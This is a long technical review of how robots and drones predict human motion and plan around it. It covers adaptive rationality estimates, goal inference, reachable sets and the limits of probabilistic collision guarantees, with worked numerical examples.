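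The reply fails when the warning comes too late for the robot to get away. Suppose someone turns and walks straight at the drone. To clear the 0.5 m square, the drone has to move 0.25 m sideways, which takes one second at its top speed of 0.25 m/s. Even if it also retreats at full speed, the person gets 0.75 m closer in that second. The drone therefore has to start moving while the person is still at least 1 m away.

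Replanning also doesn't stop small risks from adding up. If a robot accepts a true collision risk of 1% in every ten-second period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one collision within a minute is 5.9%.

### What else the safety claim assumes

Even with an exact calculation of the total risk, the 1% limit would hold only if the drone stayed within its tracking error bound, the sensors located the person accurately, the forecast probabilities were right, replanning was fast enough, and a safe plan was always available.

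The tracking error bound is the best supported of these because it has a proof, but the proof covers only the modelled drone and the assumed wind. In Herbert and colleagues' simulation, wind above 0.1 m/s would invalidate the 0.81 m bound. A finite bound may not exist, for example if the planned point can fly faster than the drone. The journal version, *FaSTrack* (2021), does not establish in general which combinations of robot and planner have a value function that converges.

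The table of V also becomes very large when the robot has many state variables. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) instead approximates V with a neural network, whose errors must be checked separately before the proof can apply.

Fisac and colleagues got accurate position measurements in the laboratory from an infrared motion-capture system, and they note that a more realistic setting would need another sensor, such as lidar. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) uses the same largest-risk rule and leaves sensor uncertainty outside its scope. If the position error has a known maximum, the planner can enlarge H by that amount on every side. An error of up to 10 cm would turn the 0.5 m square into a 0.7 m one and roughly double the risk calculated from an even forecast.

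Bajcsy and colleagues report that each drone made a new plan every 50 to 300 ms. Someone walking at 1 m/s covers up to 0.3 m in that time. If the drone hovers while it waits for the new plan, the 1 m warning distance therefore becomes up to 1.3 m, which is more than a third of the width of the room.

The last condition is hard to meet around people. Among stationary obstacles, a drone can usually stop and hover. But hovering isn't safe if a person keeps walking towards it, and Fisac and colleagues assume that the person won't make way. A drop in confidence can make the condition even harder to meet. If someone is one step away and β is near zero, each of the eight positions around that person has a forecast probability of about 12%. Hovering in any of them breaks the 1% limit, and the drone may be too slow to leave in time.

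A planner has recursive feasibility if each acceptable plan guarantees that another will exist at the next update. Bajcsy and colleagues leave this property to future work. Without it, a robot can be left with no acceptable plan, as happened in simulations by de Groot and colleagues. In one set, eight pedestrians could suddenly start to cross in front of the robot. When one did, the forecast changed between two planning cycles, no plan satisfied the constraints any more, and the robot froze in place. Three of the four planners they compared had collisions, including the one that sampled whole walks.

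### Whether the forecast probabilities are right

A 1% limit on the probability of collision means little if events forecast at 1% happen 5% of the time. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that current models of human motion can't supply reliable probabilities for the rare events that safety depends on.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a car with a 0.1% risk of a safety violation in every ten-second period would have one about every three hours, and a car with a 1% risk would have one about every 17 minutes. Human drivers have a risk below 10⁻⁷ over the same period, and Cheng and colleagues call for limits on the order of 10⁻⁸. The lowest limit they found in work with noisy-rational models was 1%. A small indoor drone does less harm than a car, so it may not need a limit as low as 10⁻⁸, but a service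 robot that meets people all day would need one well below 1%.

Cheng and colleagues tested several models on highD, a collection of drone recordings of cars on German motorways. Each model received the first two seconds of a ten-second recording and predicted the rest. Three conditions made the test easier. The training data contained situations very similar to those in the test, the models knew which lane each driver would end up in, and only errors in the first two seconds of the forecast counted, to allow for replanning.

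Gaussian models, which assume a bell curve around the expected route, were reasonably accurate down to a risk of about 1%. Below that, they often misjudged the probability of rare movements by several orders of magnitude. Combining up to four bell curves didn't help at low risks. The regions meant to contain nearly all movements also became impractically large. At a risk of about 10⁻⁷, they extended into the neighbouring lanes, so another car could hardly have driven alongside.

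The criticism applies to the noisy-rational model because, in this driving task, Cheng and colleagues define the Q-value by the distance from the expected route, which makes exp(βQ) a bell curve. The drone's Q-value is different but gives a similar result. For a distant goal, the probability of a one-metre step at an angle θ to the direct route is proportional to exp(β cos θ), which is close to a bell curve when β is high.

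The Gaussian models still worked at roughly 1%, so this doesn't refute that threshold. But a designer can't make the drone a thousand times safer just by lowering the threshold to 0.001%. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test a model that updates β. With updating, the probabilities of rare movements depend heavily on settings such as the lowest value of β and the smoothing rate, which the designer chooses without data on rare events.

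In the earlier worked example with three values of β and 10% smoothing, the software keeps a belief of about 1.3% in β = 0.1 even after the person has walked straight towards the goal for a long time. Every possible sequence of six steps then has a probability above 10⁻⁸, even if the person can choose between eight directions. A planner with that threshold would have to avoid everywhere the person could be after six steps, which in the drone's room is the entire floor.

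Methods that don't assume a bell curve need far more data. Cheng and colleagues tried quantile regression, which uses the recordings directly to estimate a region that contains a chosen share of all movements. Each tenfold reduction in the risk limit required ten times as much data. A limit of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving, and all the vehicles in the United States together covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A theoretical lower bound on the data needed rises at the same rate, so a better algorithm of this kind probably wouldn't solve the problem.

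De Groot and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the forecast is right. They suggest replacing the forecast with recorded movements, so that the guarantee would be based on how people actually move, but the method would face the same shortage of data. If the number of recordings needed also rises in inverse proportion to the limit, the 1,237 futures for a 5% limit would become about six billion recordings for a limit of 10⁻⁸.

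Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent components. Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million, if their failures are independent. Cheng and colleagues don't think this works for predictions of human behaviour. When a person does something very unusual, two predictors are likely to fail together.

Cheng's own solution, in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (2021), is to replace purely random models of human behaviour with behavioural contracts that give every road user certain duties. Each driver signals an intention, which can be distracted, yielding, aggressive or adversarial, and each intention allows a particular set of actions. The planner learns from data which actions are normal and which are merely possible. A driver may depart from the allowed set only if the new action clearly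 signals a new intention and can't lead to a collision with any reasonable action by the other driver. There are no collisions if everyone keeps to the contract, and after a collision the contract can be used to identify who broke it.

This avoids estimating the probability of one-in-a-million movements, but it requires people to follow the rules. That is more plausible on a motorway, where drivers already have legal duties towards each other, than in a room where someone stepping around a coffee spill hasn't agreed to any rules about moving near a drone.

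## When a goal or an obstacle is missing from the model

The worked examples of confidence estimation used one known goal. In most rooms the goal set has several entries, so the robot has to infer the person's goal while it estimates β. The two estimates depend on each other because a step that is poor for reaching one goal can be perfect for reaching another.

### One belief over goals and β

Fisac and colleagues keep a separate probability for every combination of a candidate β and a listed goal g. After an observed step u from position x, Bayes' rule updates all of them together:

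new b(β, g) = P(u | x; β, g) b(β, g) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g′) b(β′, g′),

where the sum runs over all combinations. The occupancy forecast is the average of the forecasts for the separate combinations, weighted by b(β, g).

Suppose the goal set contains a printer 4 m north of the person and a window 4 m to the east. The person takes one-metre steps north, south, east or west, the candidate values of β are again 0.1, 1 and 10, and all six combinations of goal and β start out equally likely. If the person steps east, the probability that the window is the goal rises from 50% to 81%. The window with β = 10 now has a probability of 44%, while the printer with β = 10 has a probability of almost zero.

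Lu and colleagues note that a joint belief avoids the assumption that the goal and β are independent. In the example, software that kept separate lists for goals and β and multiplied their probabilities would still assign an 8% probability to the person walking confidently to the printer, even though the step east has practically ruled that out.

A person can also switch from one listed goal to another. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, let the goal change at random between time steps, much as smoothing lets β change. They also estimated a parameter that plays the same role as β. They tested four versions of the predictor in 500 simulated runs with 45 candidate goals, in which the target changed its destination every 30 to 100 steps. "Accuracy" in the table is how often the target was in the area predicted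 as most likely.

| Version of the predictor | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameter, goal cannot change | 0.17 | 33% |
| Estimated parameter, goal cannot change | 0.16 | 34% |
| Fixed parameter, goal can change | 0.31 | 55% |
| Estimated parameter, goal can change | 0.34 | 61% |

Estimating the parameter improved accuracy little when the software had to treat every change of destination as noise. This fits what Baker and colleagues found about how people interpret detours. But the simulated targets moved according to the noisy-rational model and always headed for a listed goal, so the simulations don't show what happens when the goal set is incomplete.

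### A cheaper update

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten values of β and twenty goals make 200, and ten candidate walking speeds would raise that to 2,000. When a full joint belief isn't practical, Fisac and colleagues keep a single running estimate of the other parameters, written θ̄, and a belief over β alone:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β, θ̄) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, θ̄) b(β′).

In the drone example, the software keeps a running average of the person's recent walking speed and uses it both to update β and to make the forecast.

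This method works well for speed because a slightly wrong average does little harm. It works less well for goals, because the average of two goals is a place where the person may never go, and a single best guess ignores the alternatives. If the software's best guess is still the printer when the person steps towards the window, the belief in β = 10 falls from 33% to 0.003%. With the joint belief, the same step raised it to 44%. The robot would therefore keep too much distance until it corrected its guess about the goal.

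A running estimate of the goal that adapts too readily causes the opposite problem. If the software moved the estimated goal after each step so that the latest step looked direct, every walk would seem to fit the model, and β would stay high even when the forecasts were poor.

### When no listed goal fits

Suppose the person walks west, to a door that isn't in the goal set. Each step takes them directly away from the window and no closer to the printer. The numbers in this and the next two subsections come from the formulas, not from an experiment, unless the text names a study.

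| Observation | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Printer | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 step west | 64.8% | 35.2% | 0.002% | 59% | 41% |
| 2 steps west | 77.5% | 22.5% | under 0.000001% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 steps west | 87.5% | 12.5% | under 0.000001% | 59% | 41% |

Neither goal explains the motion well, so the belief moves to the lowest β and stays divided between the goals. The forecast therefore spreads out, with probabilities for the fourth step of 28% each for north and east and 22% each for south and west.

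A robot with β fixed at 10, by contrast, would put the probability that the person is heading for the printer at 99.98% after a single step west. The step had only a 0.0013% chance if the person was heading for the printer, but that was about 6,400 times its chance if they were heading for the window. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other, so a goal that explains the step badly can get nearly all the probability if the others explain it far worse.

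*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it. The software listed two goals, but the arm followed an ideal path to a third. With β fixed at 1, the belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, which would have made the arm pull towards the wrong place. The estimates of β for both listed goals stayed low. Robots that drive or fly among people face the same danger. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, a person walked between two listed goals, and a predictor with a belief over goals alone led to a collision.

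Zurek and colleagues estimate β separately for each goal with a short formula:

β̂(g) = t k / (2 (λ + extra cost for g)).

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can act, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite. The extra cost is the cost so far plus the lowest cost of finishing, minus the lowest cost from the start. After the three steps west, the extra walking distance is 4 m for the printer and 6 m for the window. With k = 2 and λ = 0.1, the estimates are 0.73 and 0.49. Three steps straight toward the printer would have given an estimate of 30.

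If all the estimates fall below a threshold, the software treats the person's aim as missing from its list. It then leaves the person in full control of the arm and requests demonstrations, from which it learns the new aim. A pedestrian won't usually give demonstrations to a passing drone, but a robot that works in the same building every day could record where people end up on walks its model explains poorly, and add those places to its goal set.

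### A predictable walk with a diffuse forecast

The person heading for the door has taken three steps west in a straight line. Anyone watching would expect a fourth, but the forecast gives it a lower probability than a step back east. A low β means that the listed goals don't explain the motion, though the motion may still be easy to predict.

A forecast made of nearly random steps makes the robot inefficient, because it has to avoid places where the person is very unlikely to go. Such a forecast can also be unsafe, because it gives very little probability to a long straight walk.

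A designer could add the hypothesis that the person keeps going in the same direction. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, the printer and the window share the rest, and the person's first step sets the direction. After three steps west, the predicted chance of a fourth step west rises from 22% to 81%. But the robot would also become confident in a straight path just before someone turns.

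### A destination behind a listed goal

The software can't detect a missing goal early if that goal lies directly behind a listed one. Suppose the printer is the only goal in the set, but the person is walking to a door 4 m beyond it. As in the drone example, the person can also stand still. All four steps to the printer fit the model, so the belief in β = 10 rises from 33% to 75% by the time the person gets there. The software then forecasts a 90% chance that they stay at the printer and a 2.5% chance that they take another step north.

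The first step past the printer reduces the belief in β = 10 to practically zero. But the forecast gives only an 8% probability to the person walking on toward the door, because the only goal in the model is now behind them. It gives standing still and turning back about 35% each.

This can leave the drone too little time. While the person is at the printer, the forecast gives only a 0.2% chance that they will be 2 m beyond it two steps later, so the planner may let the drone hover there. After the next step, the person is 1 m away and the risk is far above the threshold. At that distance, the drone can barely get out of the way, and only if it doesn't have to wait for a new plan.

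Lu and colleagues reset the joint belief to equal probabilities whenever a person leaves a goal. This removes the confidence that built up on the way there, but it doesn't add the missing destination to the model. In the example, the predicted chance of another step towards the door would be about 8% with or without the reset.

### How soon the robot can notice

Bajcsy and colleagues, who analysed the self-driving car turning left, also calculated the shortest time in which a robot can detect that its model doesn't fit. They simulated a person in a bookshop who either walked at 0.6 m/s or stood still. The software had one goal, the door, and two candidate values of β, 0 and 1. It received a new observation about every 0.45 seconds.

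When the software started from equal probabilities, the minimum time for its belief in β = 0 to reach 90% ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person began. In open space near the door, the person could walk directly away from it, which made the mismatch with the model obvious. In a cramped corner, every route that avoided the shelves was also a plausible way to the door, so detection took longer. It took longer still if the software began with high confidence in its model.

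These are best-case times, which assume the person moves as informatively as possible. Even so, someone walking at 0.6 m/s covers about 1.6 m in 2.72 seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should keep more distance from people in confined spaces, where the belief about β updates slowly. The forecast starts to widen before the belief reaches 90%, so the robot can respond somewhat earlier than these times suggest.

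### The experiment with 48 recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on recordings of 16 people, each of whom walked once in three different settings. In the first, the software's model was complete, and the person walked straight to a goal on its list. The second had the same start and goal, but the person had to walk around a coffee spill missing from the software's map. In the third, the person walked in a triangle, first to two listed goals and then back to the starting point, which wasn't listed.

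For each recorded walk, a simulated drone flew to a set destination while the software replayed the person's movements. The simulation included the drone's flight dynamics and tracking controller, and the planner applied the 1% collision threshold. Fisac and colleagues ran every walk with an adaptive β, with β fixed at 0.05, and with β fixed at 10. They recorded the flight time and the smallest horizontal distance between the drone and the person.

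| Setting | Smallest distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unmodelled spill | Largest with adaptive β | Shortest with adaptive β |
| Unmodelled third goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive β |

In the complete setting, the adaptive method's confidence started low and rose as the person walked directly to the goal. The low initial confidence did not clearly worsen distance or time. Fisac and colleagues had expected the drone with β = 0.05 to be just as safe but slower, and were surprised that it did about as well as the others on both measures.

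The results with the spill are the strongest evidence for the method. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while both fixed settings let the drone get closer. The adaptive drone also arrived sooner than the drone did under either fixed setting.

β = 10 did worse because its narrow forecast leaves no room for the person to take a detour. The poor result for β = 0.05 is harder to explain, because this setting made the robot take large detours in Fisac and colleagues' example flight. A likely reason is that a forecast made of random steps stays centred near the person's current position, while someone who walks round a spill still makes steady progress towards the goal and can leave the area that the forecast rated as risky. The adaptive forecast combines several values of β, so it covers both the direct route and some of the space beside it.

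When the third goal was missing from the model, the adaptive drone was faster than the drones with β = 0.05 and β = 10. The model was right for the first two sides of the triangle, so the adaptive drone could plan around a narrow forecast there, while the drone with β = 0.05 could not. This doesn't explain why the adaptive drone was also faster than the one with β = 10, and Fisac and colleagues give no reason. The drone with β = 10 may have been slower because it had to make late corrections when the person turned back to the start.

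### What the design leaves open

The recorded people couldn't react to the drone. *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulation benchmark that also replays recorded pedestrians, discusses this limitation. A robot that causes someone to change course isn't necessarily navigating badly, because people negotiate space with each other this way too. Replay is most realistic where people have clear priority, for example when a hospital robot carries laundry. *SocNavBench* concludes that experiments with real people are still necessary.

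Replay is a reasonable choice for the 2018 experiment because it matches Fisac and colleagues' assumption that people don't react to the drone. It also tests every method on the same 16 walks in each setting, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. But it can't show whether a person would step aside for a drone that came close, or be startled and step into its path.

The choice of baselines is a more serious weakness. Fisac and colleagues deliberately chose extreme fixed values of β, 0.05 and 10, to illustrate typical failures. Adaptive β did better than both, but a moderate fixed value might have done nearly as well. In the earlier worked example with one goal, the predicted chance of a step to the left is 18% with β fixed at 1, and 22% with adaptive β just after the person has stepped left. A useful test would tune one fixed value on some of the walks and compare it with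 adaptive β on the others. Bajcsy links to public code for the pedestrian predictor in a 2019 talk, so other researchers could run this comparison.

The experiment also has no baseline that assumes people keep their current speed and direction. Such a baseline would be strong on the third side of the triangle, where the person walks steadily to an unlisted place. The results show that adapting β is better than blindly trusting an incomplete goal set, but without this comparison they don't show that the goal set is useful.

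Smallest distance is only a rough measure of safety. It does not distinguish a brief close pass from several seconds of hovering beside someone, and it ignores the drone's speed. There is no agreed alternative. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, describes the choice of metrics as an open research problem and uses ten, including the average smallest distance to the nearest person.

There are also far too few walks to check a 1% collision risk. Even if the adaptive drone had no collisions in 48 independent flights, its true collision rate could be as high as 6% per flight at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 flights without a collision.

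Fisac and colleagues present the results as box plots, which show the median and spread of 16 values for each method. For flight time, they plot the difference between methods on each walk, which is the right comparison because some walks are harder to fly around than others. But the paper gives no table of averages and describes the time saved no more precisely than "several seconds", so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

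### Flights around real people

Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person in a room. The 2020 journal article by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues ends with a demonstration of a small quadcopter sharing a space with a pedestrian. These flights show that the predictor, planner and tracking controller can run together on a physical robot. They didn't compare adaptive β with a fixed value, so they don't add to the evidence that adaptive β is safer.

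Lu and colleagues later tried joint inference with a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room. People walked to randomly assigned places, and the robot had no information about the assignments. The software used five values of β and either 8 or 21 goals, depending on the planner.

With several people in the room, the forecasts at first covered most of the free space, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This narrows the forecast but removes some protection against a person who suddenly starts moving.

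There were also near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people's behaviour. They don't report how many there were or how β changed beforehand. The β values would show whether the robot's confidence had fallen before each near-miss, or whether the person had seemed to fit the model until the robot had no time to keep its distance.

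## Reachable sets as an alternative to probabilities

A forward reachable set contains every position a person could reach, however unlikely. It would therefore include a fourth step west by the person walking towards the unlisted door, which the occupancy forecast rated as less likely than a step back even though the person had already taken three steps west. The set soon becomes too large to plan around, so researchers have looked for ways to shrink it without leaving out the person's actual position.

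### Computing the set

Bajcsy gives the formal definition:

FRS(x, t) = {x′ : x′ = ξ(x, t, u(·)) for some allowed u(·)}.

Here u(·) is a course of action from now until time t, and ξ(x, t, u(·)) is the position that someone starting at x reaches at time t by following it. A position x′ is in the set if at least one allowed course of action leads there at time t.

There are infinitely many courses of action, so software can't try them one by one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead tracks the edge of the set as it grows. It uses a value function V(x, t) that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside, and that satisfies

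∂V/∂t + max over u of [∇V · f(x, u)] = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x).

The function l(x) describes where the person is at the start, usually as the distance to the edge of a small region around them, with negative values inside. The velocity f(x, u) is the speed and direction that the action u gives a person at x. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, which is straight outwards from the set. The product ∇V · f is therefore the rate at which someone taking the action u moves outwards, and the maximum is this rate for the fastest such action. The first term, ∂V/∂t, is the rate at which V changes at a fixed spot. Since the two terms add up to zero, V falls at each spot as fast as the person could be approaching it.

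Suppose the person walks at 1 m/s and starts within a circle of 10 cm radius. At a spot 3 m from the centre, V starts at 2.9. The slope of V has length 1, so at this walking speed V falls by 1 every second. It reaches zero after 2.9 seconds, and the spot joins the set.

The equation comes from considering the last short interval, dt, of a walk. A person at x at time t + dt was at about x − f(x, u) dt at time t, so V(x, t + dt) is the minimum of V(x − f(x, u) dt, t) over all actions u. For small dt, this is V(x, t) minus dt times the maximum of ∇V · f over u, which rearranges to the equation above. V can have kinks where its gradient isn't defined, and viscosity solutions, which Crandall and Lions introduced, handle these.

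For someone who can walk in any direction, solving the equation only reproduces a disc. It becomes useful when the allowed actions depend on the person's position or on the robot's belief. Solving a related equation backwards in time gives the backward reachable tubes that safety monitors use.

### How close a low-confidence forecast comes

In their 2020 journal article, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues connect confidence-aware forecasts to the full reachable set. A planner with a collision threshold of zero would have to avoid exactly that set, apart from errors caused by the grid.

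With a threshold above zero, the planner ignores part of the reachable set, and how much depends on β. Bajcsy's thesis compares the grid cells that have a probability of at least 1% with the full disc. At β = 10, only a few cells in the direction of the goal qualify, while at β = 0.05 the qualifying cells fill a much larger part of the disc. When the recorded person turned to avoid the coffee spill, the adaptive forecast also covered a fairly large area but still pointed towards the known goal.

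The share of the disc that these cells cover shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 cells can have a probability of 1% or more. If the cells are 25 cm wide, 100 of them cover 6.25 m². At 1 m/s, that is at most half of the disc's 12.6 m² after two seconds, and at most 22% of its 28.3 m² after three.

The planner adds up the probability inside a region rather than checking single cells, but it has a similar problem. Suppose a forecast for an open hall is as uncertain as possible, with the probability spread evenly over the whole disc. After 2.8 seconds, the chance that the person is in any given 0.5 m square drops below 1%, and the planner treats the entire disc as free. Here, greater uncertainty about the person makes every path look safe. A reachable set avoids this problem because a position stays in it however many other positions it contains.

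Bajcsy suggests using the comparison as a design aid. If a robot replans every 0.3 seconds, the designer can check how much of the 0.3-second disc the low-confidence forecast covers at a given threshold, and lower the threshold if it covers too little. A plan is certain to avoid a collision if the tracking error bound around each planned position doesn't overlap the full reachable set, so coverage close to 100% brings the robot close to that guarantee, though Bajcsy doesn't present the method as a formal guarantee.

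The argument also depends on confidence falling quickly when the model stops fitting. A larger smoothing rate ε makes it fall faster, but the thesis says that a designer can make it fall as fast as desired by choosing a small ε. In the worked example on smoothing, a belief with ε = 0 needed 23 sideways steps to recover from ten direct ones.

### Keeping every action that is likely enough

Bansal and colleagues take a middle course between the forecast and the full set. They use the robot's model of the person's goals only to rule out very unlikely actions, and then treat all the remaining actions as equally possible. The rule for an allowed action is

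P(u | z) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the designer chooses and z is a joint state that combines the person's position with the robot's belief about their goal. P(u | z) is the average of the action's probabilities under the different goals, weighted by that belief.

The belief has to be part of the state because it affects which actions are allowed later. If the software used the starting belief throughout, it would in effect let the person pick a new goal at random before every step. Instead, it applies the δ rule to the updated belief after each possible step. In continuous time the belief b changes at the rate

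db/dt = γ (b⁺ − b) + k(b).

Here b⁺ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the step, γ is the number of observations per second, and k(b) represents people changing their minds. With this equation and the person's velocity, the software can solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for position and belief together. Bansal and colleagues call the result a belief-augmented forward reachable set. The planner then avoids every position that appears in the set with at least one belief.

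In their example there are two goals, and the person's heading follows a bell curve around the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45°. For a distant goal, that is about the same spread as β = 2 in the drone example. Suppose one goal is 45° to the person's left and the other 45° to the right. Because headings vary continuously, the rule compares δ with a probability per radian. The table shows which headings it allows.

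| δ | Equal belief in both goals | 90% belief in the left goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107° left to 107° right | 123° left to 50° right |
| 0.2 | 78° left to 78° right | 103° left to 21° right |
| 0.3 | 35° left to 35° right | 86° left to 1° right |

At δ = 0.1, the set includes the path straight to the right-hand goal even if the robot assigns 90% probability to the left-hand one. A low threshold therefore makes the set robust to a wrong starting belief. At δ = 0, the set includes everything with a non-zero probability.

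A high δ makes the set smaller but can exclude what the person actually does. At δ = 0.3 and equal belief, the rule allows headings between the goals but excludes walking directly to either of them. At 0.31, it excludes every heading. A high δ also reinforces the robot's initial belief. Bansal and colleagues computed a set that started with an 80% belief in one goal. With a high δ, the only actions allowed at first led towards that goal, and each of them raised the belief in it further, so the whole set shifted towards it. With δ = 0.1, the set spread towards both goals.

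### When the set is sure to contain the person

Bansal and colleagues state that the method is safe if every action with P(u | x; λ\*) ≥ δ also has P(u | z) ≥ δ, where λ\* is the person's true goal, which the robot doesn't know. The robot's belief may therefore be wrong about how likely the actions are, as long as it doesn't rule out any action that is likely enough for the true goal. If the condition holds, the set contains every position that the person can reach through such actions.

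This condition is much weaker than requiring correct probabilities, and it can hold for a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose the true goal is straight ahead, with the same 45° spread. At δ = 0.1, headings up to 81° to either side are likely enough for that goal, and the robot's equal belief allows up to 107°, so the condition holds. It also holds at δ = 0.2, where the limits are 61° and 78°, but fails at δ = 0.3, where they are 46° and 35°.

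The condition can fail even when the person's goal is on the list. For someone walking to the left-hand goal, headings up to 126° left meet the threshold δ = 0.1, but the equal belief allows only 107° because it puts half its weight on the other goal. About 5% of that person's steps would fall between these two limits. The designer can close the gap by choosing a lower threshold for the set than for the actions it has to cover.

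The condition as stated also concerns the belief at one moment, while the set covers several seconds during which the belief keeps changing. The guarantee holds over the whole forecast only if the condition stays true along the person's path. Neither the robot nor its designer can check this directly, because it depends on the person's true goal.

### The test with two listed goals

Bansal and colleagues simulated a person who walked midway between two listed goals. The robot planned a path around the person when it used the belief-augmented set. A Bayesian predictor that left the least likely positions out of its forecast led to a collision.

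The Bayesian predictor failed even though walking straight ahead is a likely first step, and the most likely one if the goals are at 45° to either side and equally probable. It failed because it gives a low probability to many such steps in a row. For someone heading for the left-hand goal, a step straight ahead is one standard deviation off course, and in the model the next error is equally likely to go left or right. If the goal is far enough away that its direction hardly changes, the chance of averaging at least 45° off course towards the middle is 2.3% over four steps, 0.13% over nine and 0.003% over sixteen. The same applies to the right-hand goal, so the forecast splits into two branches and the person walks into the gap between them.

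The reachable set has no such gap because it doesn't multiply probabilities. It includes any sequence of steps that each pass the test, and steps straight ahead pass until that heading becomes too unlikely. These steps also leave the belief unchanged, since they favour neither goal. As the person moves forward, the goals shift further to the sides, and the heading between them becomes less likely under both. At δ = 0.2 the rule stops allowing that heading 45% of the way to the line between the goals, and at δ = 0.1 it does so 84% of the way.

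Bansal and colleagues repeated the test with a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and a real person. A motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times a second. According to Bajcsy's thesis, the robot's goal was behind the person's starting position, so the two had to pass each other. When the robot used the Bayesian predictor, its plan led to a collision, but when it used the belief-augmented set, it corrected its course early and reached the goal.

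The thesis also reports that the robot had to leave the test area when it used the full reachable set. The person walked at about 0.6 m/s and each plan covered six seconds, so the full set grew into a disc more than 7 m across. The robot's top speed was 0.6 m/s.

### What the test leaves open about adaptive β

The Bayesian predictor in this comparison considered only the two goals, and its noise was fixed at a 45° spread around each. The test therefore shows that inferring a goal is not enough when the true goal is missing, but not that a robot which also adapts β would have collided.

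The noisy-rational formula shows roughly what such a robot would do. Suppose both goals are 3 m away, the person can step in eight directions, and β is equally likely to be 0.05, 1 or 10. One step straight ahead lowers the belief in β = 10 from 33% to 5%, and a second lowers it to less than 0.1%. The forecast probability of a third step straight ahead is then about 10%, so a planner with a 1% threshold would avoid the spot where that step would land. But the probability of a longer straight walk would soon fall below the threshold, as it did for the person heading for the unlisted door. Adapting β would therefore make a collision less likely here but would not rule it out.

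The test also suits the reachable set unusually well, because the missing goal lies where the bell curves of the listed goals overlap. If the person turned around and walked to a door directly behind them, the heading would have a probability density below 0.01 per radian, and every threshold in the table would exclude it. Adaptive β would do better here because a step away from both goals is strong evidence against the model. The two methods handle different errors, and Bajcsy's thesis lists combining them as future work.

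The question still matters in practice because robots continue to rely on lists of goals. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) describes a planner that intercepts a moving target in a crowd. For each nearby person, the planner starts with equal probabilities over a finite set of goals and updates them with Bayes' rule.

### A wider comparison

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) compares the predictors on more kinds of error. It counts a prediction as accurate if the person's true positions stay inside the predicted region over the whole forecast. It measures caution as the region's size as a percentage of the full reachable set, which is itself always accurate and has a caution value of 100%.

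In the first group of simulations, the person headed for a listed goal at five noise levels, ranging from no noise to completely random headings, with seven starting positions for each level. According to Bajcsy's thesis, the belief-augmented set took up about 45% of the full set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian region, and its accuracy stayed high at every noise level. Two further groups used seven unlisted goals and seven unlisted obstacles. The Bayesian predictor lost accuracy as the walks departed further from the model, and the belief-augmented set lost less.

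One scenario closely resembles the coffee spill. A person headed for one goal had to go around an obstacle that the robot didn't know about, and the detour made them appear to be headed for the other goal. The robot's belief shifted sharply to the wrong goal, and most of the Bayesian forecast shifted with it, but the person's true path stayed inside the belief-augmented set.

These results are weaker evidence for the set than they seem, because a region twice as large will contain the person more often whatever its shape. A fairer test would lower the Bayesian predictor's threshold until both regions were the same size and then compare their accuracy. The study again fixed the noise at 45° for both predictors, so it doesn't compare the set with adaptive β either.

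### Bounding the time to learn

Since the joint state includes the belief, the same calculation can show how long the robot will need to recognise what a person is doing. The designer picks a hypothesis, such as "the person is walking straight", and allows only the actions that are likely enough if it is true. The software then finds the earliest time at which the reachable set includes a belief of at least 90% in that hypothesis. This is the best case, in which the person moves as informatively as possible. Replacing the maximum in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a minimum gives the worst case, in which the person moves as uninformatively as the allowed actions permit.

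Bansal and colleagues' times of 3.2 and 11.2 seconds for telling a straight walk from random movement come from such a calculation. The straight walker's heading had a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, and δ was 0.3. A step straight ahead is then 25 times as likely for a straight walker as for a random one, and two such observations raise the belief that the person is walking straight from 10% to over 90%. A step at the edge of what the rule allows is only 1.9 times as likely, so seven are needed. The reported times have the same ratio, 2 to 7.

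Bansal and colleagues give the slowest heading as 15° off the straight line, which must be approximate. With their settings, the rule allows only 13°. Beyond 14.5°, a step is better evidence for random movement than for a straight walk, so if someone kept veering by exactly 15°, the robot would never conclude that they were walking straight.

The worst-case learning time thus depends heavily on δ. A random walker has a probability of 0.16 per radian for every heading. If δ were below that, the rule would allow steps that count against the true hypothesis, and the learning time would have no upper limit. However, a low δ also makes the predicted set robust, so designers have to balance robustness against learning time.

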